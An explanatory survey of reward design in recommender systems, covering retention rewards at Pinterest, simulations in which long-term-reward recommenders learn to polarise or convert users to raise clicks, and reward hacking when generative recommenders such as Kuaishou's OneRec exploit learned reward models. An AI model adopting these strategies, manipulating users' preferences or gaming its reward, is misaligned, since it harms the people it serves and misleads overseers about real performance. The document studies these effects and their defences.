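The negative reward subtracts a fixed amount each time a user enlarges an image, closes it almost immediately and does nothing of value afterwards. The reward for new interests is 1 if the user engages with an item unlike all of their existing interests, and 0 otherwise. Pinterest represents items and interests as lists of numbers and counts an item as new if its similarity to every interest is below 0.6. Such items count double in training.

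The first two rewards enter the ranking formula as predictions with their own weights. Engineers tune the weights automatically to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. The table gives the results on Pinterest's home feed for core users, whom Pinterest identifies by their behavior, and for everyone else. A "successful session" has at least one action such as a save, a search or an enlarged image.

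| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Negative patterns | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The new-interest reward led 0.18% more of the weekly users to engage with two or more kinds of interest, and it raised saves on the home feed by 0.42%. Pinterest then added deeper-session rewards to other parts of the app. The search version raised the number of searches that led to a meaningful action by 0.25%, and the notifications version raised weekly users by about 0.11%.

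Pinterest's negative reward initially penalised any enlarged image that a user closed within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among non-core users. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Further analysis showed that half a second was a better limit for non-core users. With that limit, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both core and non-core groups, and hides and reports fell.

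The increases in weekly users are the best evidence that these rewards improve retention. Successful sessions are weaker evidence because the count includes some of the actions that the rewards encourage. The home feed tests also lasted only about a month. Pinterest's researchers report that people return a median of 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, but they note that this is only a correlation. For example, someone with a free weekend may both stay longer and return sooner.

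A deep session can even mean that the user hasn't found what they want. If someone finds the right lamp at once and leaves, the recommendation receives no reward for session depth, but it receives a large one if they save ten lamps because none is quite right.

### Habit, lack of alternatives and the power to leave

Even a perfect measure of retention wouldn't show why people return. A parent may open an app every day because the school football club posts its match times nowhere else. A subscriber may keep paying for a streaming service out of habit, or because they forgot to cancel. A reward based on retention would count both as satisfied users.

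The risk of losing users does put some pressure on companies to serve them well. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The harm showed up in retention, although a count of searches would have suggested higher engagement. The pressure is probably strongest where people pay every month and can easily switch, because each cancellation costs the company money.

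Retention is a coarse measure of how well a recommender serves its users, though. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep opening the app until a session would leave them worse off. A retention reward therefore responds mainly to people who are close to leaving, and the feed can get much worse for loyal users before the reward falls. A recommender may also keep people by changing what they want, and their return visits would look just like those of users it had served well.

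## Whether long-term rewards teach a system to change its users

Because some tastes bring more engagement than others, a recommender rewarded over many visits could learn to change what its users like.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cycling videos and 20% of conspiracy videos, but comes to believe the conspiracy after ten videos and then clicks on 80% of later ones. Over 30 recommendations, cycling videos get 15 clicks. Conspiracy videos get 2 clicks from the first ten and 16 from the other twenty, for a total of 18. A policy rewarded for clicks over all 30 recommendations therefore does better by changing the user's beliefs. If the reward covered fewer than 20 recommendations, the policy would do better with cycling videos.

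Long-term rewards can teach a system on a real platform to change its users only if recommendations can change tastes, the new tastes bring in enough engagement to make up for the early loss, and the system learns the strategy during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes might bring in more engagement: a platform may have more content to suit them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

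A ranker trained only on the next click has no such incentive, because later clicks never enter its training. It would choose cycling every time, because the chance of a click is 50% against 20%. But it can still change tastes by accident. If people grow fonder of whatever they see, a ranker that correctly identifies someone's favourite subject will strengthen that preference by showing it.

### What simulated recommenders learned

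*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether a learner meant to look only one step ahead might still exploit changes that its own output causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause such changes by altering who uses the service or what each user likes.

In their simplest reinforcement learning test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should defect, and with standard training it did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran many learners and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. The outer loop favoured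 learners that were earning points from recent cooperation.

A platform could create an outer loop like this without meaning to. If engineers train many next-click rankers and keep the ones with the best retention after three months, they are selecting over a three-month horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that users become more interested in any topic the recommender puts at the top and visit more often when they like what they see there. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This happened only with recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less change, so better recommenders may be more likely to exploit the effect.

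*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Citing research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan. They capped the chance of a click at 75% and trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each choice.

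With left-wing users, the trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarised in the simulation, and the policy showed them mostly centrist articles.

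This can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user loses 0.3 clicks on average, so five lose 1.5. If they raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 50%, fifteen later left-wing articles make up the loss, and a larger rise gives a net gain over the same number of articles. However, a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one got a similar number of clicks. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet the system kept learning to do it in repeated training runs.

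Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle. Users start near one point and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The study compared a policy rewarded only for the next step with one rewarded over the long term. It scored the items users chose against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed through "natural" shifts, the study's term for changes in taste under random recommendations.

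| Policy | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy without a penalty got the most engagement, but it shifted people's preferences so far that they would originally have disliked what they were now choosing. The next-step policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

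All of these results come from simulated users, and the researchers built in the effects that the policies exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. The simulations show that standard training methods can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists on a real platform.

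### Penalties, path-specific objectives and shorter horizons

The penalty in the table works by training a policy on the sum of all three scores, so the policy gains little from items that only the changed user would like. The penalised long-term policy scored 16.05 in total, against 6.33 without the penalty, an expected improvement because it was trained on that total. Its engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary next-step policy, and few companies would accept such a drop.

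A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. The model ranked the policies correctly but scored the manipulative ones too high. In one case it estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised policy whose true total was 3.36.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If the baseline is a user's initial tastes, the penalty applies even when a recommender gets a teenager interested in chemistry. A baseline of random recommendations allows tastes to change somewhat, but it is a strange model of life without a recommender. If half the catalogue is celebrity gossip, a random feed is half gossip, and the tastes it produces are no more natural than any others. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes of someone who could take in all the content, but no such person exists.

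Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for changing tastes instead of penalising the change. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action only along approved causal paths. For a recommender, it can be written as

value(a) = expected reward if the system shows a, but tastes develop as they would have under a default action

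The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for a penalty. If the baseline for the user who likes cycling is a cycling feed that leaves the user's tastes alone, conspiracy videos get 20% of 30, or 6 clicks, against 15 for cycling, so the system no longer gains by converting the user. But if the baseline is a feed that would have converted the user after ten videos anyway, conspiracy videos get 18 clicks, again more than cycling videos.

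The 6 clicks are also impossible to measure, because a platform would have to show someone 30 conspiracy videos and observe how they would have responded if the videos had not affected their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify such effects without further assumptions, so designers must rely on simulation or approximation.

Users' tastes may change even when the system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, and each slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users always grew more interested in what they saw, so even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if tastes are stable enough that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely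 to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but say that stability is hard to prove.

A platform could also shorten the horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three effects of doing this. A shorter horizon prevents the system from learning strategies that take many steps, and it leaves less time for later rewards to make up for any reward lost in influencing users. But it also prevents the system from accounting for long-term harm. Clickbait gets a click today and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that counts only today's click will choose it. The paper reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon would bring clickbait back, and the outer-loop results suggest that it might not even remove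 the incentive to influence users.

### Which preferences should count

The earlier proxies failed because they measured satisfaction badly. Even a perfect measure would fail here, because the converted user really does enjoy conspiracy videos. Someone has to decide whether to judge the recommendation by the user's old preferences or their new ones.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with a hypothetical user, Bob, who rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. Three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and each has a flaw.

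| Which preferences judge the recommendations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the user had at the start | Can lock in views the user might have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
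| Those at the time, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave little for the system to do |
| Those at the time, counting only the next step | Still allows clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All sets the user might come to have, none of which may prefer life without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning mostly use the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Judging by the user's initial preferences can push people away from those preferences, even though it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

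The formal problem doesn't settle which changes are acceptable. If opera replaces the conspiracy theories in Bob's example, the numbers stay the same, but many people would approve of the change. The French culture app pass Culture exists partly to change young people's tastes in this way. Companies also deliberately reward some kinds of influence. Pinterest gives extra reward when people take up new interests, and Zhang and colleagues describe an approach based on the idea that recommendations satisfy listeners in the long run by helping them form habits around particular items. A rule against all influence would prohibit these rewards as well as Bob's conversion.

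The paper's last option avoids the disagreement by allowing only influence that every possible version of the user would prefer to having no system. But Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the only permissible policy in his case is to do nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean on a video app, which has to show something.

### What happened to real viewers

The argument depends on recommendations being able to change people, and political opinions are the best-studied case. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments in which 8,883 participants used a site that imitated YouTube, with videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions. A week later they watched a starting video and chose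 what to watch next from four recommendations at a time, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others two took each side.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but they didn't substantially change political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence didn't substantially change attitudes either. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania lab that built the site, reports one exception, which is that conservatives moved slightly to the right.

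These results count against the idea that a single session of one-sided recommendations turns large numbers of people into extremists, but they are much weaker evidence about long-term rewards. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and an effect too small to detect in that time could build up over months or fade within days. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft covering three of the experiments, also notes practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. The draft lists an unrestricted research grant from Meta among its funding. Most importantly, the researchers fixed the slant themselves. Unlike in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, no policy was learning which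 videos would change a particular viewer.

Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The randomised experiment on X mentioned earlier did find a shift in political views. Opinions about gun control may also be harder to change than a taste for a type of video, and changing either would increase a click-based reward.

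A change in the recommender can easily be mistaken for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The researchers attribute this to a change in the feed rather than in people's tastes. They argue that many users already liked celebrity videos but had been getting too few of them, and that the recommender learned this from their responses to the campaign and kept showing them similar videos.

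### Telling learned influence from ordinary changes of taste

People's tastes also change because they grow older, make friends or get bored, so a change during months of using an app doesn't show that the app caused it. To find out whether a long-term reward caused the change, a platform would have to randomly assign some users to a policy with that reward and others to a next-click policy. Such a test could run for months, as Kuaishou's test of its retention policy did.

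Clicks during the test can't show whether tastes changed, because the two groups see different videos. After the test, the platform could give both groups the same feed, chosen by a recommender with no record of what either group had watched, and ask both the same survey questions. If the groups behave alike, the earlier difference in clicks probably came from what the recommenders had learnt about them, as in the sleep campaign. If they still choose differently, the long-term policy probably changed its users' tastes.

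That result still wouldn't show that the policy had learnt to change users' tastes, since a next-click ranker can change them by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a stricter test, which compares the trained policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two make different recommendations in the same situation, the policy is exploiting its influence on users. Nobody can run this second training on real people, but a platform could approximate it with a model of its users in which tastes don't respond to the feed.

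Logs could provide another clue. A policy that has learnt to change users gives up clicks now to get more later, as the simulated one did when it showed right-wing articles to people it had already identified as left-wing. Exploration also gives up clicks, but it should fade as the recommender becomes more certain of a person's tastes. Engineers have good reason to investigate if a policy keeps showing someone items it predicts they will ignore, long after their tastes are clear, and their engagement with something else then rises.

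Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experiments on real users raise ethical questions. But platforms already test long-term rewards on millions of people. Surveying participants and showing them all the same feed at the end of those tests would reveal more about the effects on users without exposing more people to the policies being tested.

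## Using a learned model as the reward

Most of the rewards described so far depend on what users did with items they saw. A recommender that learns only from this behavior mostly learns to imitate the system that chose those items. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes this as a ceiling. To get past it, a platform has to train the recommender on items it has not yet shown to the user. A reward model scores these items by predicting how good each recommendation would be.

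### Scoring items nobody has seen

Reward models matter most for generative recommenders such as OneRec, which recommend items by generating their semantic IDs, short sequences of codes derived from each item's content. OneRec can generate IDs for 512 videos per request, but a platform typically has only one opportunity to display results for each request (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *OneRec*). If it shows six videos, it gets no user feedback on the other 506.

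A simple rule can replace the reward model. A candidate earns 1 if it is the item the user chose next in the logs, and 0 otherwise. However, most candidates earn 0. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 16 candidates for each training example in five Amazon shopping datasets. At the start of training, the candidates included the right item for only 11% to 42% of examples, depending on the dataset. Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Interests to Semantic IDs* that when every candidate misses, the recommender learns nothing from the example because all the rewards are equal.

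The shopping site Taobao had a similar problem with a language model that chooses the settings of its recommendation pipeline for each request. According to the *MARS Technical Report* (2026), engineers first scored each resulting list by comparing it with what the user clicked on, added to their cart or bought over the next two days. This gave 26% of the settings a score of zero and left all the candidates tied in 52% of requests. With a reward model, both figures fell below 0.1%. The more precise scores make training possible, but they can still rank the candidates incorrectly.

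OneRec's reward model learns to predict clicks, long views, likes and other actions, then combines these predictions into a "P-Score" for each user and video. The P-Score replaces the hand-set weights in the ranking formula, though engineers still decide how much each action counts when they train the model. Kuaishou's shopping recommender, *OneMall* (2026), uses the company's live ranking model as its reward model.

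### The training loop

Most of these systems use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which AI developers first used to train language models on reasoning problems.

1. Engineers train a starting policy to predict users' logged choices.
2. The policy generates a group of candidates for one user. OneRec generates 512, for a random 1% of users.
3. The reward model gives each candidate a score r.
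4. The system calculates each candidate's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
6. The updated policy generates the next group.

Suppose four videos score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.255, so their advantages are 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The policy becomes more likely to generate the first video for this user and less likely to generate the last two. Because one network serves everyone, the change also affects what it generates for other users.

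### How training finds the reward model's errors

Like any search for high scores, this loop can favour items that the reward model overrates, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-scoring item will be overrated by about 0.09 on average in a group of 16, and by about 0.15 in a group of 512. Training then makes that item and similar ones more likely, so the next group contains more overrated items. An ordinary ranker can also pick overrated items, but it doesn't learn to produce more of them.

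Kuaishou saw signs of this when it used the predicted probability of viewing as the reward. Engineers compared a version that took its training candidates from the fixed starting model with one that took them from the policy as it improved. The second version raised the predicted probability by a further 5.6%, but in live tests its gain in app time over Kuaishou's older system was only slightly larger, at 1.56% compared with 1.51%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes "slight reward hacking" to a poorly chosen reward. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the gain in watch time also grew, from 5.35% to 6.19%, and more viewing doesn't always mean more time in the app.

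In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case. They trained a language model to recommend industrial and scientific products from Amazon, and measured accuracy by how high the right product appeared in the top ten. Rewarding exact matches gave an accuracy of 0.122, rewarding textual similarity to the right product gave 0.039, and using a conventional recommender's score as the reward gave 0.041. The latter two rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. *MiniOneRec* (2025), which shares several authors with that paper, found the same pattern with a conventional recommender's score. Neither study established which part of that score the trained model was exploiting.

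### The part of the score that is the same for everyone

Li, Li and colleagues (November 2026) investigated that question in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, using Amazon data on beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports products (19,679 users and 10,052 items). The policy was a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they first trained to predict each user's next product. It generated semantic IDs in half the tests, and in the other half each product had a single unique token.

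The reward came from SASRec, a conventional model that predicts the next item from a user's history. The researchers trained it on the same histories and then froze it. Training the policy continued for 400 steps, in which it generated 16 candidates for each history and SASRec scored them. One control replaced the scores with random numbers. Another used a rule that rewarded an exact match and penalised wrong candidates, especially those the policy had ranked highly.

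The main measure was the number of products the policy ranked first for at least one test user. The table gives averages over three runs with semantic IDs. The hit rate is the share of users whose next product was in the top ten.

| Reward | Beauty, distinct top items | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, distinct top items | Sports, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
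| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Rule | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item averages only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, divided by the item's spread | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training on SASRec's scores cut the number of distinct top items by 36% for beauty and 80% for sports. With single-token products, the number fell by 37% and 64%. The random reward changed almost nothing, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. The comparison with the rule is less exact because the rule version used a higher learning rate with semantic IDs.

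When SASRec ranked the whole catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products in first place. The policy therefore lost variety that was present in the scores, so SASRec alone doesn't explain the loss.

To find out how, the researchers split each score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

where m(i) is item i's average score across users, estimated from 4,000 histories, and ε(u, i) is how far user u's score departs from it. A policy trained only on the averages recommended hardly anything but a few dozen products. One trained only on the departures recommended many more than the policy trained on the full score. The effect also grew in steps. With semantic IDs on the beauty data, doubling the average's contribution left 358 distinct top items, halving it left 1,349 and removing it left 1,830. This is good evidence that the averages help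 to cause the narrowing, though Li and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of it they cause.

An example with two users and three products suggests why the averages have so much influence.

| | Shampoo | Nail polish | Beard oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben's score | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Item average | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana's score minus average | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Ben's score minus average | 0 | −4 | +4 |

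Ranking products by score gives Ana nail polish and Ben beard oil. But a policy that can't yet tell Ana from Ben does best by recommending shampoo to both, for a reward of 8. Either of the other products would average 5. GRPO doesn't prevent this. It subtracts each user's mean score of 6, which leaves shampoo at +2 for both users. Nail polish gets +3 for Ana and −5 for Ben, and beard oil gets the reverse. In a network that serves both users, the two updates towards shampoo add up, while those for the other products partly cancel out. Once the policy recommends shampoo to everyone, learning to tell the users apart would raise the reward only from 8 to 9.

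Subtracting each item's average removes the shortcut. Recommending shampoo now earns nothing, and the policy can earn a reward only by learning which users want which products. But recommending a product everyone rates 1 also earns nothing, so the corrected reward can't distinguish products everyone likes from products everyone dislikes. The policy has to learn that difference from its earlier training.

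Whether the beauty result counts as reward hacking depends on what the platform wants, because the hit rate barely changed. But a platform that checked only this rate would have missed a loss among users whose next product was of middling popularity, for whom hit rates fell by 9% to 56% across the four settings. Subtracting the averages, though, caused a small but statistically significant drop in the beauty hit rate with semantic IDs. These tests used old purchase and review data, so they can't show whether shoppers would prefer the wider range.

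### Kuaishou's comparison of reward sources

OneRec's first version relied on its reward model for reinforcement learning. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives two reasons for changing this. Generating and scoring extra candidates took so much computation that Kuaishou did it for only 1% of users, and the policy could exploit biases in the reward model. By then, OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the company had plenty of real user reactions to its recommendations. It could use them directly, through the reward that compares each play with the user's plays of videos of similar length.

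Kuaishou tested three versions of the new system. One used the reward model, one used direct feedback, and a hybrid used the reward model for newly generated candidates and feedback for videos users had seen. The table shows changes on the main app compared with the first OneRec.

| | Reward model | Direct feedback | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
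| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Follows | +7.265% | +2.007% | +8.458% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

The first OneRec also used a reward model, so most of the gain in the first column probably comes from the new network design. All three new versions share that design, so they can be compared with each other.

The reward model, which the report calls susceptible to hacking, raised likes and comments far more than direct feedback did. This is unsurprising because the P-Score includes predicted likes and comments, while the feedback reward counts mainly playing time, so the test changed both the source of the reward and what it measured. To isolate the effect of the source, Kuaishou would have to compare rewards based on predicted and actual playing time, or on predicted and actual likes.

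Real people gave the extra likes and comments, so the policy wasn't just finding videos with inflated predictions. Searching for high scores also produced real improvements in an earlier live test. When Kuaishou used the reward model to pick the best of 512 candidates from the first version of OneRec, the gain in app time over the older system rose from 0.01% to 0.54%, and a 2.00% fall in likes became a 2.43% rise.

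Some reward hacking could still have occurred. If predicted likes had risen by 20% and real likes by 7%, the policy would have exploited the reward model's errors while also improving the feed. The report doesn't give the predicted changes, so nobody outside Kuaishou can check. More comments also don't mean that users were better off, regardless of which reward was used.

The small differences in the table also mean little. In Kuaishou's earlier test of the same direct-feedback set-up, comments rose by 6.392% instead of 0.944%, and time in the app by 0.227% instead of 0.299%. The reward model and direct feedback differ in app time by only 0.03 percentage points, less than those two tests do. The gap in comments is much larger, and the reward model also led on Kuaishou Lite, where comments rose by 11.3%, compared with 4.0% for direct feedback.

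To keep the system simple, Kuaishou used only direct feedback in the larger version it later tested. Among its other products, the search system *OneSearch-V2* (2026) dropped its separate reward model on the grounds that such models overfit to a narrow part of the logs, while OneMall kept one.

### Comparing the defences

The standard defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training fully optimised this objective, the policy would choose item i with a probability proportional to

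π₀(i) · exp(r(i) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. With β = 1, overrating an item by one point makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With β = 0.01 the factor is about 10⁴³, which is no restraint at all. This may be why Li and colleagues found that raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 changed the number of distinct top items by no more than about 23. A far stronger penalty would hold back improvements as well as errors, because it can't tell them apart. (OneRec uses no KL penalty. It continues to train the policy on logged choices during reinforcement learning, which has a similar purpose.)

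The usual penalty also covers only the candidates that the policy generates. Chen and colleagues found that training can worsen the ranking further down the list, even with a rule-based reward. Their rule treats every candidate except the logged one as wrong, although a similar user may well choose one of the others. On office products, training improved the top ten, but the share of users whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The drop matters because many generative recommenders pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. Adding a term that kept the starting model's relative scores for 16 items outside the generated group raised the top-500 share to 52.1% without harming the top ten. However, such a term also preserves the starting model's mistakes.

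Removing item averages is more precise because it targets a known weakness. On the sports data with semantic IDs, it left 699 distinct top items, compared with 192 for the stronger KL penalty and 349 for a penalty on popular items. It does not correct reward model errors specific to one user, such as overrating gambling videos for someone who has just given up betting.

Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models give a video 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, its reward is 0.4, so the policy gains little from exploiting the errors of only one model. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tried four kinds of scorer, one at a time, and each reduced the number of distinct top items in every setting, so taking the lowest of the four scores would probably not have prevented the narrowing. Combining different kinds of evidence,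 as Kuaishou's hybrid does, is more promising, though the hybrid's results were a compromise between its two sources and not better on every measure.

Fresh feedback can correct errors that the models share. If a reward model predicts that 8% of people will click on an item and only 2% do, retraining on those results will lower the item's score. Taobao retrains its reward model every day on the latest two months of logs, but keeps it frozen during each reinforcement learning run. Freezing keeps the target stable but lets a policy exploit the same error until the run ends. The *MARS Technical Report* gives live results for the full system, including a 5.22% rise in the share of users who bought something in one part of the site, but no test of how much daily retraining contributed. Fresh feedback arrives only after people have seen the bad recommendations, and if the platform never shows an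 item, feedback corrects that item's score only indirectly, if at all.

Rule-based checks can catch some errors before anyone sees them. *VARG* (2026), a shopping search system, gives further rewards only to identifiers that belong to real items. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the retailer JD, combines a reward model with a relevance check to reduce reward hacking. Chen and colleagues note that without this check, reinforcement learning left GenRec's top-50 hit rate below that of its starting model.

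A policy can also exploit a check used as a reward. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the identifiers that OneRec generated matched no real video, so engineers added a reward for valid ones. When they checked only the five most probable of 128 candidates, validity among those five soon reached 100%, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. Checking five at random raised overall validity to 95%, because the policy could no longer earn the reward by making only the most probable candidates valid.

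Kuaishou used another rule against content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's videos. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed more of these videos than the older system had. Engineers lowered the videos' P-Scores whenever the videos' share of recommendations passed a set limit. This cut their exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. The rule depends on recognising these videos, so a content farm can escape the penalty by making its videos look original.

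## How creators adapt to the reward, and what limits it

Creators act as a second optimiser, adapting to the ranker much as the ranker adapts to its users. The ranker picks the highest-scoring items available, and creators then make more of what it picked. A content farm that disguises copied videos is also adapting to the ranker.

In early 2012, YouTube gave so much weight to video responses (clips that users posted to answer other clips) that they appeared almost automatically at the top of the suggestions beside the original. A group of women whom other users called "reply girls" answered popular videos with short, often irrelevant comments and used thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Alejandra Gaitan, who posted as "thereplygirl", reportedly earned around $100 per video and close to $1,000 for the most popular ones. Many viewers pressed "dislike", but YouTube's system counted dislikes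 as engagement, so they pushed the videos up.

The original idea was reasonable, because a response to a video usually interests the people watching it. That stopped being true once creators learned that they could earn money by posting responses, and others copied them. In March 2012, YouTube switched to watch time, which removed most of the profit because viewers left these clips quickly. Gaitan predicted that the change would "kill almost every reply channel". The switch also gave other creators a reason to adjust the length of their videos.

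### What kind of content a ranker attracts

Researchers model this competition as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator can gain by changing only their own. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study creators who want as much exposure as possible. A list of numbers c describes a user's tastes, and another list sᵢ describes creator i's item. The probability that the user sees that item is

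pᵢ(c) = exp(c·sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ / τ)

where c·sᵢ measures how well the item matches the user's tastes. The temperature τ sets how strictly the ranker favours the best match. Near zero, the best match gets all the exposure. A higher temperature spreads exposure around, as random exploration does.

Suppose half the users care only about jazz and half only about chess. Four creators each make an item that scores 0.71 with both groups, so each gets 25% of the exposure. One creator considers switching to pure jazz, which scores 1 with jazz fans and 0 with chess fans.

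| Temperature | Share among jazz fans | Share among chess fans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.03% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

Creators gain by specialising at the low temperature but not at the high one. Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature is high enough, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from the average taste. They also computed equilibria from the film ratings of 943 people and the listening records of 13,698, and at a temperature of 1, creators converged on similar content in both datasets.

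Exploration might therefore discourage the niche content it is meant to help. In Su and colleagues' test at Google, exploration helped more uploaded videos find an audience, but the test didn't measure what creators decided to make next. Google also reserved slots for new videos instead of adding randomness to the whole ranking. The model also makes the strong assumptions that creators know everyone's tastes, are equally skilled and can make exactly the item they want.

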